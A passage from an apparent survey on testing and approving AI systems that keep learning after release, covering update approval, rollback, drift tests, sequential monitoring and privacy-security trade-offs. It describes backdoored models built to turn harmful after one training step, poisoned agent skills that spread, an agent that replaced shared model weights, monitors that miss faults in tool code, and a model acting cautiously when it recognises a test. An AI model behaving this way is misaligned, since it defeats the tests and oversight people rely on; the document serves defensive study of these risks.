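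It may be more useful to stop the system from altering the parts that judge its changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protected layer that contains the tests, the test data, the rule for accepting updates and the record of past decisions. The system may change its model, training procedure or task code, but not this layer. Otherwise, an agent that can rewrite its own update rule could also remove the check on its changes. The protection depends on correctly set permissions. Irregular's coding agent had access to the weights of a model that other applications shared, and so was able to replace it.

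### Approving updates before they take effect

In Wu and colleagues' procedure, the system proposes a change, and the protected layer freezes both the candidate and the current version and compares them on fresh data. It adopts the candidate only if there is strong evidence of improvement, and it limits the total chance of error across all updates. Weak checks are not much use. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a policy that approved changes after trying them on only eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs at one accuracy setting.

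Approval applies only to what was tested. Testing one trained model provides little evidence about what the same training procedure will produce next time. A company that wants to approve an update rule once and then let it run therefore needs evidence from repeated runs of the training procedure.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing every update ideal, but infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. If 2,000 employees each had their own copy of the office assistant that changed daily, confirming a gain of 0.03 for every copy would take more than three million trials a day.

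A system can also become unsafe over a series of updates, even if each update passes its test. This can happen when each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the last and the losses add up, which researchers who study the approval of medical prediction models call "bio-creep". Wu and colleagues avoid this by requiring every update to improve on the current version, always on the same metric. But this protects only what the metric covers. If it covered only accuracy, an assistant could gain a point of accuracy and lose a point of honesty with each update, and every update would pass.

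Even a direct test of refusals may give little warning that a model is about to become unsafe. Earlier research that Bach and colleagues build on found that small random changes to a safe model's weights barely affect its refusals, but that refusals suddenly collapse once the changes pass a certain size. A series of updates could therefore move a model towards that point while its refusal score stayed at, say, 98%, and the next update could move it past. To measure how close a model is, a developer can alter its weights in many random directions and see how far they can move before it becomes unsafe. Bach and colleagues did this with 100 directions, but consider it too computationally demanding to repeat throughout training.

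DER offers some protection against slow drift because it compares every new version with scores from the original safe model. That protection would weaken if the developer replaced the stored scores after each update, since the baseline would then drift too.

### Pausing and rolling back

When an update turns out to be harmful, the developer can stop the learning and restore an earlier version. This works even against faults that no test anticipated, provided somebody notices them. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o this way, but only after it had reached the public. A gradual decline is harder to reverse because there may be no obvious version to go back to.

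A rollback also has to cover every part of the system that learned. Suppose an update on Tuesday makes the office assistant too willing to accept corrections, and by Thursday it has stored three false addresses in its shared memory. Restoring Monday's weights would make it more careful, but it would still give out the false addresses. Restoring Monday's memory as well would remove them, along with any genuine corrections staff had made since. The company could keep the genuine corrections only if it had recorded which version of the assistant stored each correction and where the correction came from.

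A rollback cannot undo some effects. Wu and colleagues note that restoring an old version does not bring back spent resources or missed opportunities, and it cannot retrieve a medical form sent to a stranger. Pausing learning has its own risks if the world keeps changing. A heating program that stopped learning in summer might not keep the bedrooms warm enough in winter, so the care home would need a safe fixed schedule in the meantime.

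## How can a system be tested if it changes after the test?

A test result applies only to the version tested. Testers of an adaptive system therefore have to keep testing it as it learns or predict how it will change. Repeated testing causes statistical problems and takes a lot of work when every user has a separate copy. Prediction could take less work, but nobody has yet shown that it works over months of learning.

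### Why release tests expire

The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malicious software. It then learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that giving way usually satisfies people. Six months later it refuses less often, although nobody attacked it, and the test report no longer describes the version in use.

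According to the essay, a test result for a system that keeps learning has a half-life. If learning changed the system's answers to a random 2% of the test questions each week, about half of the answers would have changed at least once after 34 weeks. The essay gives no measured rate, and real changes may come in jumps, so a developer cannot simply look up how long a result stays valid.

Developers usually do much of a model's safety training late, once it has gained its main abilities, and then freeze the model so that nothing overwrites this training. If a system keeps learning after release, later learning could overwrite its safety training. Learning after release also weakens other precautions. A developer may remove dangerous instructions from the training data, but the system could read and remember them after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that developers adjust their monitoring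 tools to suit the released version. As the system learns, these tools may raise alarms about things the system now does correctly and miss new faults.

Testers could simulate months of use before release, but realistic memories are hard to invent. A tester can put a thousand made-up notes into the office assistant's memory, but real notes would be connected to one another, because staff would act on the assistant's answers and then write back about the results.

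Testing can change the system. An assistant that learns from test questions may learn to pass tests without becoming any safer. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, then deleting the copy. The assistant could still learn elsewhere what a test looks like and behave more cautiously when it recognises one.

### Two models that pass the same tests

In a black-box test, the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such test of the released version, however thorough, can show that a model will stay safe after its next update.

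They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input x and an output y that the model must not give in reply. A model f is aligned in the static sense if

f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

An update on a dataset V then moves the model's weights θ by one step:

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where L is the model's error on V and α is the step size. The model is robust to V if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, whatever the value of α. Real updates take many steps, so asking for safety after one is a modest demand, though asking for it at every step size is stricter.

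The theorem holds for any forbidden pairs and any update data, under mild technical conditions. A model can be aligned before the update but not robust to it, and a tester cannot distinguish such a model from a robust one, even with unlimited questions.

Two models that give identical outputs in every test can behave differently after the same training step. A toy model with two weights, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, shows how. In model A both weights are 1, while in model B they are 10 and 0.1. Both models return exactly the number they receive, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Each model then trains for one step on a single example, where the input is 1 and the right answer is 0.9, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Both models are wrong by 0.1, but the change to each weight is proportional to the other weight. Model A's weights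 both fall to 0.99, so it now returns about 98% of its input. Model B's second weight falls from 0.1 to zero, so it returns zero for every input.

Bakman and colleagues do something similar in larger networks by building a matrix into one layer and its inverse into the next. The two matrices cancel when the model answers a question but not when it learns. With enough spare weights, somebody can choose the matrix so that one training step on V produces a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way has no fixed upper limit and can grow in proportion to its spare weights.

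To see whether language models can behave like this, the team trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters to answer safely at first, but harmfully after one further training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often it responded safely to a collection of harmful requests.

| When tested | Ordinary model | Deliberately fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
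| After one step on the 32 instructions | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| After one step on others from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| After one step on instructions from another collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| After one step on school maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave similar results. In other experiments, one update step made fragile models give false answers to trivia questions or reveal information that they had appeared to forget. But with a step size one-tenth as large, the team could not produce a model that was safe before the update and harmful after it.

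The theorem shows only what can happen. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training produces fragile models, and the ordinary models barely changed after one step. A thorough enough test might also have found small differences between their fragile language models and the ordinary ones. The result matters most to a company that builds an adaptive system on a model somebody else trained, because the supplier could have planted the weakness and trained the model to pass the well-known tests.

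As a fairly simple precaution, the company can update a copy of the model on data like the data it expects, then test the copy. A trial step on general instructions would have exposed the fragile Llama model immediately, but a trial on maths problems would have revealed almost nothing. The Oxford essay also suggests finding the parts of a network that produce refusals and checking that they are intact after each update. This might reveal damage before behaviour changes, but current methods for finding such parts assume that the model does not change.

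### What repeated tests can prove

Suppose the office assistant answers 300 independent test questions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If staff ask 2,000 questions a day, that still allows up to about 20 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 fails, the company would need about 30,000 questions without a failure. The questions would also need to be varied, because 300 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.

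That limit applies to one version, so the company might repeat the test every week. Suppose each weekly check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Over 52 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The company could divide the 5% by 52, allowing each check a false-alarm chance of about 0.1%, but it would miss more real changes and have to decide in advance how many checks to run.

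Sequential tests let people look at the results as often as they like. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes one kind, which turns each result into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 as long as nothing is wrong. The tester multiplies the e-values together to get a running score. Ville's inequality guarantees that if nothing is wrong, this score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test lasts.

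For example, a company might accept a failure rate of 1% and want to know if it rises to 5%. Each failure multiplies the score by 5, because failures are five times as common at the higher rate. Each safe answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The average multiplier is exactly 1 when the failure rate is 1%. If the rate is 5% from the start, the score will reach 20 after about 90 questions on average. After months at the acceptable rate, a score will be close to zero and will take longer to reach 20 if failures become more common, so the company should start new scores at intervals and divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among them.

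*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses sequential testing to detect changes in a language model's behaviour. The test detected changes with hundreds of prompts, few enough to run it between full safety evaluations.

Ordinary practice is much less reliable. A common way to monitor AI products is to have a language model judge their answers and to rerun a standard statistical test after every new result. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran such a test on scores from a judge that had not changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of cases.

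The judge can change too, because its provider may update it without notice. A falling score could then result from a worse product or a stricter judge. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of answers that people have scored and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these answers, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. The method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 trials with a real update to the judge. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 trials.

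Sequential tests also rely on assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found that one type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried, on real forecast streams whose results were not independent of one another. It recommends reporting how often a monitor raises alarms on data known to be clean. In the same study, the system's automatic response to alarms caused the harm, so developers should be careful about letting an alarm alone trigger a rollback.

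### The cost of testing every copy

Personalised systems take more work to test because each copy needs its own tests. If a company has 10,000 copies and tests each one weekly on 1,000 prompts, it needs 520 million runs a year. At Li's prices, judging the answers would cost about $811,000 a year with a strong model ($0.00156 per judgement) or $101,000 with a cheap one ($0.000195), on top of the cost of running the copies. A product with a copy for each of 100 million users would need 5.2 trillion runs a year. People would also have to deal with the alarms. If each weekly check had a 5% false-alarm rate, 10,000 healthy copies would produce about 500 false alarms a week.

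The company can save money by using the cheap judge for every answer and the strong one for a sample. In Li's experiments, this, including the checks on the judge itself, cost 64% as much as using the strong judge for every answer. A less sensitive version cost 21% as much.

Testing a sample of copies saves far more. If the company picks 300 copies at random and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of its copies would fail. But 1% could still be 100 people with an unsafe assistant, and the sample doesn't show who they are.

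Another option is to retest a copy automatically when it has moved too far from the version tested. The Oxford essay calls this a drift bound. It is hard to decide how to measure the distance. Model B's output fell to zero even though its weights changed by only about 0.1 in total. A short behavioural test is probably a safer trigger than measuring the weights, though it can miss changes that its questions don't cover.

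### Forecasting how a system will learn

If nobody can test every version of a system, testers could study how it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to find out what behaviour a system could develop, and how likely ordinary use or an attacker is to cause it. They also want forecasts for each copy of the system, based on its current state and the experiences it is about to have.

One proposal is a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of a system learn over many sessions. Testers can write the inputs themselves, use simulated people who react to each copy's answers, or let the copies choose what to do next. The sandbox periodically pauses learning to test each copy's abilities and tendencies. For example, testers might give each of a hundred copies of the office assistant a simulated year of staff messages, including some mistaken corrections,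 and run a safety test after every simulated month.

Each run provides examples of a state, the experiences that followed and the behaviour that resulted. Developers can use these examples to train a predictive monitor, a separate model that forecasts how released copies will change. It might estimate a 20% chance that a copy will start accepting unchecked corrections within a month. Its forecasts are calibrated if about 20% of the copies given that estimate do so. Researchers have built an early version that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a single conversation, but a product would need forecasts over a much longer period.

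Forecasts may fail because of chaos, in which tiny differences grow rapidly. If the difference between two copies of a system doubles with every session, a difference of one part in a thousand will grow to the whole scale in about ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. Weather forecasting has the same difficulty, even though meteorologists know the equations well. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible in systems that learn through context, memory or weights, but they have not measured it in any.

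A system may also have several stable states, called attractors, and its early experience may determine which one it settles into. An office assistant that starts with accurate information might attract careful staff, whose corrections keep it accurate. Another copy might pick up a few early errors, so that careful staff stop using it and it learns mostly from careless ones. If every sandbox run starts well, testers will learn nothing about the bad state.

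A pair of diverging runs can demonstrate chaos, and a single run can reveal a new stable state. But no number of runs without harm proves that a harmful path doesn't exist, and an attacker can deliberately search for one.

Developers might avoid some of these problems by choosing update rules that are easier to predict. A contractive rule shrinks the differences between copies of a system. The delivery program from earlier uses such a rule, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new time. If two copies start at 30 and 40 minutes and receive the same data, their estimates will be less than a minute apart after 22 deliveries. Anyone who controls the data therefore controls the estimate, so a predictable system is not necessarily secure. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, and pausing or reversing learning when its behaviour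 becomes hard to predict. Rewarding a system for curiosity would reveal more of the states it can reach but make it more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding it for avoiding surprises would make it steadier but might trap it in a bad state.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple stable states. They accept that this may be true but say that only experiments can settle it. Some people might prefer to rely on filters that block harmful outputs. They would keep the filters, but expect filters to miss some new abilities or catch them too late. Researchers could also test a system after every learning step, as in traditional online learning, but they reply that this suits only a few well-defined tasks.

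Another objection is that users can already build new kinds of agent from a released model, so complete testing before release is impossible. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this is a problem and see trajectory testing as part of the solution. Critics might also point out that developers already explore possible behaviour by attacking and retraining models before release. This work does seem to ignore the particular experiences a system will have in use, but it differs from trajectory testing only in degree, since a series of trial updates is already a small sandbox. The proposal is an argument for a research programme, and nobody yet knows how accurate its forecasts would be.

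### A protocol for systems that keep learning

Testers can start without good forecasts by making two identical copies of the system. They let one learn from a series of tasks and give the other the same tasks with learning switched off. At each checkpoint, they duplicate the learning copy, freeze the duplicate and ask it a fixed set of questions that neither copy has learned from. They then discard the duplicate and let the learning copy continue. Chance can make identical copies develop differently, so testers should repeat the whole process several times.

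Five things are worth measuring, and tests published in 2026 cover parts of each.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Closest existing test | What that test omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention of safe behaviour | Compare the learning copy with its frozen twin | SEABench | Repeated checks over a long period |
| Persistence of an attack | Plant harmful content, start a clean session and make harmless requests | SkillMisevo-Bench | Months of ordinary use |
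| Recovery | Repair the system, resume learning and test again | EVOMAL's removal test | Proof that every copy is gone |
| Privacy loss over time | Count all the secrets revealed so far | SEABench's privacy cases | Leaks that build up across versions |
| Task performance | Test old and new tasks at every checkpoint | EvoPathBench | Safety |

An overall refusal rate is not enough to test whether a system has retained its safety behavior. Suppose a system is given the same 200 safety requests before and after learning, and afterwards it complies with ten it used to refuse and refuses ten it used to accept. Its refusal rate is unchanged, but 10% of its decisions are different. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes a measure called boundary drift, which records such changes request by request. Testers then have to check whether each change was an improvement.

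*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared learning agents with identical copies that couldn't learn, on 48 sequences of personal-assistant tasks. The learning agents could change their instructions, memory or tools while they worked, but learning was turned off during the safety tests. Learning raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. It also led to 316 safety failures in 720 tests, compared with none for the copies. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to.

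The frozen twins' zero failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search looked for tests that the twin passed and the learning agent failed. A fairer comparison covers all the test questions tried during the search. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). The results are good evidence that learning from ordinary tasks can cause harm, but they do not show how often it would do so in normal use, because even these questions came from a search for failures.

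SEABench also tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent responds. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked much better when the agent had changed its memory or instructions than when it had changed a tool. The agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests persistence with SkillMisevo-Bench, the benchmark for self-written skills mentioned earlier. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, attacks in a clean session succeeded 16.0% of the time when the agent had learned from no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% figure is a necessary baseline because some failures would have happened without any learning.

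Recovery takes longer to test. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* sets out a cycle in which testers plant an item, let the agent adapt, wait, trigger the item and record any harm. They then repair the agent, check the repair, let learning resume and check again. The last check matters because the agent may have copied the item before the repair. In the EVOMAL experiments, agents produced between 31 and 64 new malicious skills from eight planted ones, so an agent that looked clean after losing the original eight could still cause harm later. Testers should report how many updates they observed after the repair, since a clean result after ten updates is weak evidence that the agent will still be safe after a hundred.

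Privacy tests should count the total number of secrets leaked over time. Suppose testers plant 100 secret codes and can extract five of them each month. If the same five leak every time, the yearly total is five, but if five new ones leak each month, it is 60. An attacker who keeps a copy of every answer would then have all 60, although each monthly test shows a 5% leak rate. Testers should also compare saved versions of the system with one another, as an attacker might.

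Without a measure of task performance, a system that refuses every task would look perfectly safe. The survey recommends including some tasks that cannot be done within the rules and recording how often an agent correctly stops. Testers should compare this with how often the agent gives up on tasks it could have done safely.

Averages can hide serious losses here too. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoPathBench, which tests agents in simulated trading. An agent learns a task, then three unrelated ones, and then faces the original task again. Agents using a method called SkillOpt lost an average of 0.53 points more than agents that did not learn, but the gap was 5.2 points among the worst tenth of losses in each group. Agents using most of the other methods lost less than those that did not learn. Safety researchers could also report the worst tenth,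 since it is hard to tell from an average over 10,000 copies whether a few have become dangerous.

Long tests remain rare. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes one that followed an agent through more than 800 steps of learning from harmless web tasks. The success rate of attacks on the agent rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. This is a small rise in a single experiment, and other runs might have gone differently. But a release test cannot detect such a slow change, and a weekly test would probably miss it if it compared each version only with the one before.

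## Do safety, security, privacy and performance conflict?

Safety, security, privacy and performance sometimes conflict, but researchers have proved only a few of the conflicts unavoidable. The others depend on the methods developers use, and better methods have already reduced some of them. Some protections serve two goals. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained once or updated once or twice, so it does not show how the effects of these conflicts build up in a system that keeps learning.

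### Privacy and accuracy

The noise that differential privacy adds during training obscures individuals' data, but also the patterns the model is supposed to learn. Google trained a billion-parameter language model privately from the start, with ε of at most 2 per 1,024-token sequence. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares it with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. The private model answered 11.2% of trivia questions correctly, against 39.8% for Gemma 3, and 51.8% of easy science questions, against 71.3%. It performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 had a newer training recipe, so privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

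In return, the private model reproduced none of about a million training passages that Google tested. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the passages most likely to be memorised.

Weakening the privacy guarantee may recover little of the lost accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, private fine-tuning with ε = 3 lowered a small Llama model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 90.1% to 75.3%. Weakening the guarantee to ε = 8 raised accuracy only to 77.1%.

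A better starting point can recover much more. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained models to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using 591,884 images from five datasets. The scores below are AUC percentages, so random guessing would score 50.

| What the model had learned from beforehand | Without differential privacy | With ε of at most 1 |
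|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| Unlabelled web images | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Other chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Other chest X-rays, learned privately | 84.4 | 77.2 |

Pretraining on chest X-rays instead of labelled photographs reduced the performance loss from privacy protection from 17.8 points to 5.1. However, the privacy guarantee then doesn't cover the patients whose X-rays were used for pretraining. Protecting them as well lowered performance by about five more points.

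Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If ε and δ are both zero, the result cannot depend on anybody's data, so the model learns nothing. At more useful values, the loss varies greatly with the method. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces results from models that predict people's incomes, with ε set to 0.1. Privacy lowered the accuracy of a neural network from 84.1% to 84.0%, and that of logistic regression, a simpler method, from 83.8% to 62.6%.

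Developers can also use more computing power to offset the noise that private training adds, since averaging over more examples at each step dilutes it. Google Research's *VaultGemma*, an article on the same language model, explains that private training needs much larger batches of examples and more computation. The batch size is a problem for a system that updates often, because a few hours of data may not fill a large enough batch.

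Privacy protection can also reduce safety if it makes a model produce more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older language model, on recent Wikipedia articles and asked it to write about the same topics. On AI topics, an automated checker found 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after differentially private training with ε = 16, and 31.6% with the stricter ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning. The strictest version had therefore learned almost no new facts, but it still wrote full articles and filled the gaps with invented facts. An invented detail in a summary of a patient's treatment could do more harm than a missing one.

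### The cost to small groups

Private training often reduces accuracy most for small groups. Examples that differ from the majority tend to produce larger changes to the model, and private training shrinks these changes the most because it limits each example's influence. Some training methods make this worse by automatically lowering the limit as the model improves.

*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a program that estimates the average of a set of numbers. About 60% of the numbers are near 0 and 40% are near 1, so the right answer is 0.4. Each number pulls the estimate towards itself. Once the limit on each pull has shrunk so far that every pull is equally tiny, the 60% outweigh the 40% and the estimate falls to 0. Setting a minimum for the limit brought the estimate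 back to roughly 0.4. On two image datasets, the same change raised accuracy on the class with the lowest accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

Small groups may also need privacy protection more. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted test examples in a set of coloured digits and estimated how much a model revealed about each, measured by ε. The estimate was at least 1.145 for an example from a minority group and 0.043 for one from the majority. A defence that removed the most exposed examples therefore removed mostly minority ones, which lowered accuracy for minority groups.

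The evidence on fairness is mixed, however. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that the uneven losses varied with the dataset and the measure of accuracy. Choosing settings specifically for private training helped, but not reliably, and testing settings on private data also leaks some information. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that privileged groups lost the most accuracy. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, found no larger gaps between groups in private medical models that started from pretrained ones. But Xu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, shows mathematically that pretraining may not help when the earlier data differs greatly from the private data.

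### Secure aggregation and poisoned updates

Secure aggregation lets the server in federated learning add up participants' changes to the model without seeing any individual change. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its change and the other subtracts it. If two phones have changes of 3 and 5 and their secret number is 70, they send 73 and −65. Neither number reveals anything useful alone, but they add up to 8, the correct total.

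Secure aggregation also hides poisoned changes. In the earlier example, 99 phones each sent 1 and an attacker sent 401. The server receives only the total of 500, which it would also receive if all 100 phones had sent 5. It can't take a median or cap the attacker's change, because these robust aggregation methods need the individual values.

A server that can only add updates cannot avoid this conflict. According to *GuardFed* (2025), Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination of updates, including any sum or weighted average, can tolerate even one malicious participant.

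But a server can use cryptography to check the phones' changes as well as add them. A phone can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its change lies between −2 and 2, without revealing the change. The server could then enforce the same cap of 2 as in the earlier example. The main drawback is the extra computation. *PRoVeFL* (2026) aims to make aggregation private, robust and verifiable at the same time, and *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) combines existing robust aggregation rules with a way of encoding updates to protect privacy.

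*DSFL* (2025) explores another option, which is to aggregate in groups. If the 100 phones formed ten equal groups, nine groups would each total 10 and the attacker's group would total 410, so the server could discard that total. It would also lose the changes from the nine honest phones in that group, and each person's change would be hidden among ten instead of a hundred.

Giving up secure aggregation would not solve the problem either. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) shows that attackers can still disguise their updates as honest ones.

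### Robustness and leakage

Adversarial training, a common defence against inputs altered to cause mistakes, trains a model on such inputs. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that it makes membership inference easier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it raised the attack's accuracy from 57.4% to 75.7%, where guessing gives 50%. All six defences they tested increased leakage of membership information.

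The trained model correctly classified 96% of altered training pictures, but only 47% of altered pictures that were not in its training data. An attacker could therefore alter a picture and use the model's confidence to judge whether the original was in the training data. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.0% to 87.3%. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had already proved in *SoK* (2016) that accuracy and resistance to attack can conflict when a model learns from limited data, which suggests that more data might ease this conflict.

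Recent work suggests that robustness also makes a model's training data easier to reconstruct. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a face recognition model to recreate the faces of people in its training data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) found that three defences against this attack worked by making models rely on patterns that are useful for recognition but invisible to people. Relying on these patterns also makes a model easier to fool. For each percentage point that reconstruction fell, accuracy on altered images fell by 0.31 to 5.4 points, depending on the size of the alteration. When the researchers trained a model to use such patterns, successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, which is good evidence that the patterns cause the protection.

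*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) showed that much of the apparent success of some newer defences in avoiding this trade-off came from testing them against weak attacks. Simple changes to the attack raised its success rate against one defence, NegLS, from 10.5% to 69.2%. Across 13 kinds of training, it was generally easier to reconstruct faces from models that were harder to fool. The researchers leave open whether a practical defence could avoid the conflict. Their experiments cover attacks on face recognition models by attackers with full access to the model, so the conflict may be weaker in other settings.

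Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain why a defence against one risk often changes another. This fits the membership results well but not the reconstruction results. Torp and colleagues found that a model that had memorised randomly labelled pictures resisted reconstruction, whereas hiding more than 97% of each picture's pixels during training did not prevent reconstruction. Reducing memorisation may therefore help against membership inference but not against reconstruction.

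### Logs and personal data

To investigate a harmful update, a company needs to know what the system learned, when and from whom. But a full log copies the personal information in the messages it records. An office assistant that receives 2,000 messages a day would log 730,000 in a year, all readable by anyone who broke into the log. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe a broader tension between transparency and confidentiality, which they consider inherent.

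The size of the conflict depends on what the log contains. An administrator tracing a false address needs to know which account supplied it, when, and everything the assistant made from it, but doesn't need the text of every other message. The company could replace each message in the log with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. An investigator who obtained the original message could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. Somebody could work out a short message by calculating the codes for likely ones and comparing them with the log, so the company should include a secret key in the calculation.

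Part of the conflict would remain, because nobody can repeat an update exactly after deleting its data. If a company deletes messages after 30 days and discovers an attack six months later, it may be unable to work out how the attack succeeded.

### Freezing, learning and later protections

Freezing all of a model's parameters prevents it from forgetting its safety training, but also from learning anything new. Freezing only some of them is a compromise, and it can protect privacy as well as safe behaviour. TL-DMI, one of the defences that Torp and colleagues tested, trains fewer of a model's parameters on private images. It reduced the rate of successful reconstructions from 88.2% to 19.0%, while the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.1%. The protection was weaker than it looked, because the improved attack by Smith and colleagues raised the success rate against a TL-DMI model from 15.1%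 to 45.9%.

Adaptive systems also need to learn new protections without losing old ones. For example, somebody may ask a company to delete their data from a model that has already had safety training. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six language models two kinds of safety, privacy or fairness training in sequence. In 57 of 144 cases, the second kind reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the first protection. It reversed more than a tenth of the earlier gain in only 31 of those cases. In 81 cases, it strengthened the first protection.

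Of the 48 cases that combined safety with privacy, 17 produced a conflict. All five of the larger reversals occurred when the model unlearned private information after its safety training, the order a deletion request would usually produce. In one small Gemma model, unlearning reversed about 70% of the safety gain. Meng and colleagues ran each sequence only once, so a repeat might give different results. Real systems may need more than two protections, but *Landseer* (2026) notes that existing methods of combining defences handle only two at a time.

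Meng and colleagues then tried a penalty that applied only when new training pushed the model's internal signals against the earlier protection, leaving the model free to change in other ways. In the six conflicts they tested, the penalty removed nearly all the reversal of the earlier protection and kept about 97% or more of the second protection's benefit. This suggests that protecting safe behaviour need not reduce learning much. The conflict is unavoidable when the new task requires behaviour that the protection forbids, such as obeying a harmful request.

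### Protections that serve two goals

Reducing overfitting can improve both performance and privacy, because a model that generalises better treats its training examples more like new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that regularisation and dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, gave the best balance of privacy, accuracy and computation required among the defences it tested. Unusual examples remained exposed to these attacks even in models that generalised well.

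Records of where information came from help with both security and privacy. They help an agent reject unauthorised instructions and help an operator find every copy of data that a person wants deleted.

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, since it restricts the influence of every record, including an attacker's. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Changing k records is equivalent to changing one record k times, so the factors multiply:

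Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where D and D′ now differ in k records. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If a backdoor would otherwise appear by chance in 1% of training runs, the attacker could raise that to at most 2.7%. With 100 records, the factor is about 22,000, which is no useful protection. For this backdoor, the limit passes 100% at just 47 records. An attack with more records might still fail, but the guarantee no longer rules out success. Keeping the factor at 2.7 against 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments described earlier, would require ε = 0.004.

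The same limit applies to honest people. Suppose only ten patients in a hospital's data have a rare disease. With ε = 0.1, their records can make the model at most 2.7 times as likely to learn to recognise it as it would be without them. No pure differentially private method can avoid this, because the limit depends on ε and the number of records, not on who supplied them or why. For a group with thousands of records, the limit is too loose to explain a large loss of accuracy, so better training methods may be able to reduce that loss. A hospital could also collect more records from a small group, provided that an attacker cannot supply them.

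## How are learning systems approved when they will change after release?

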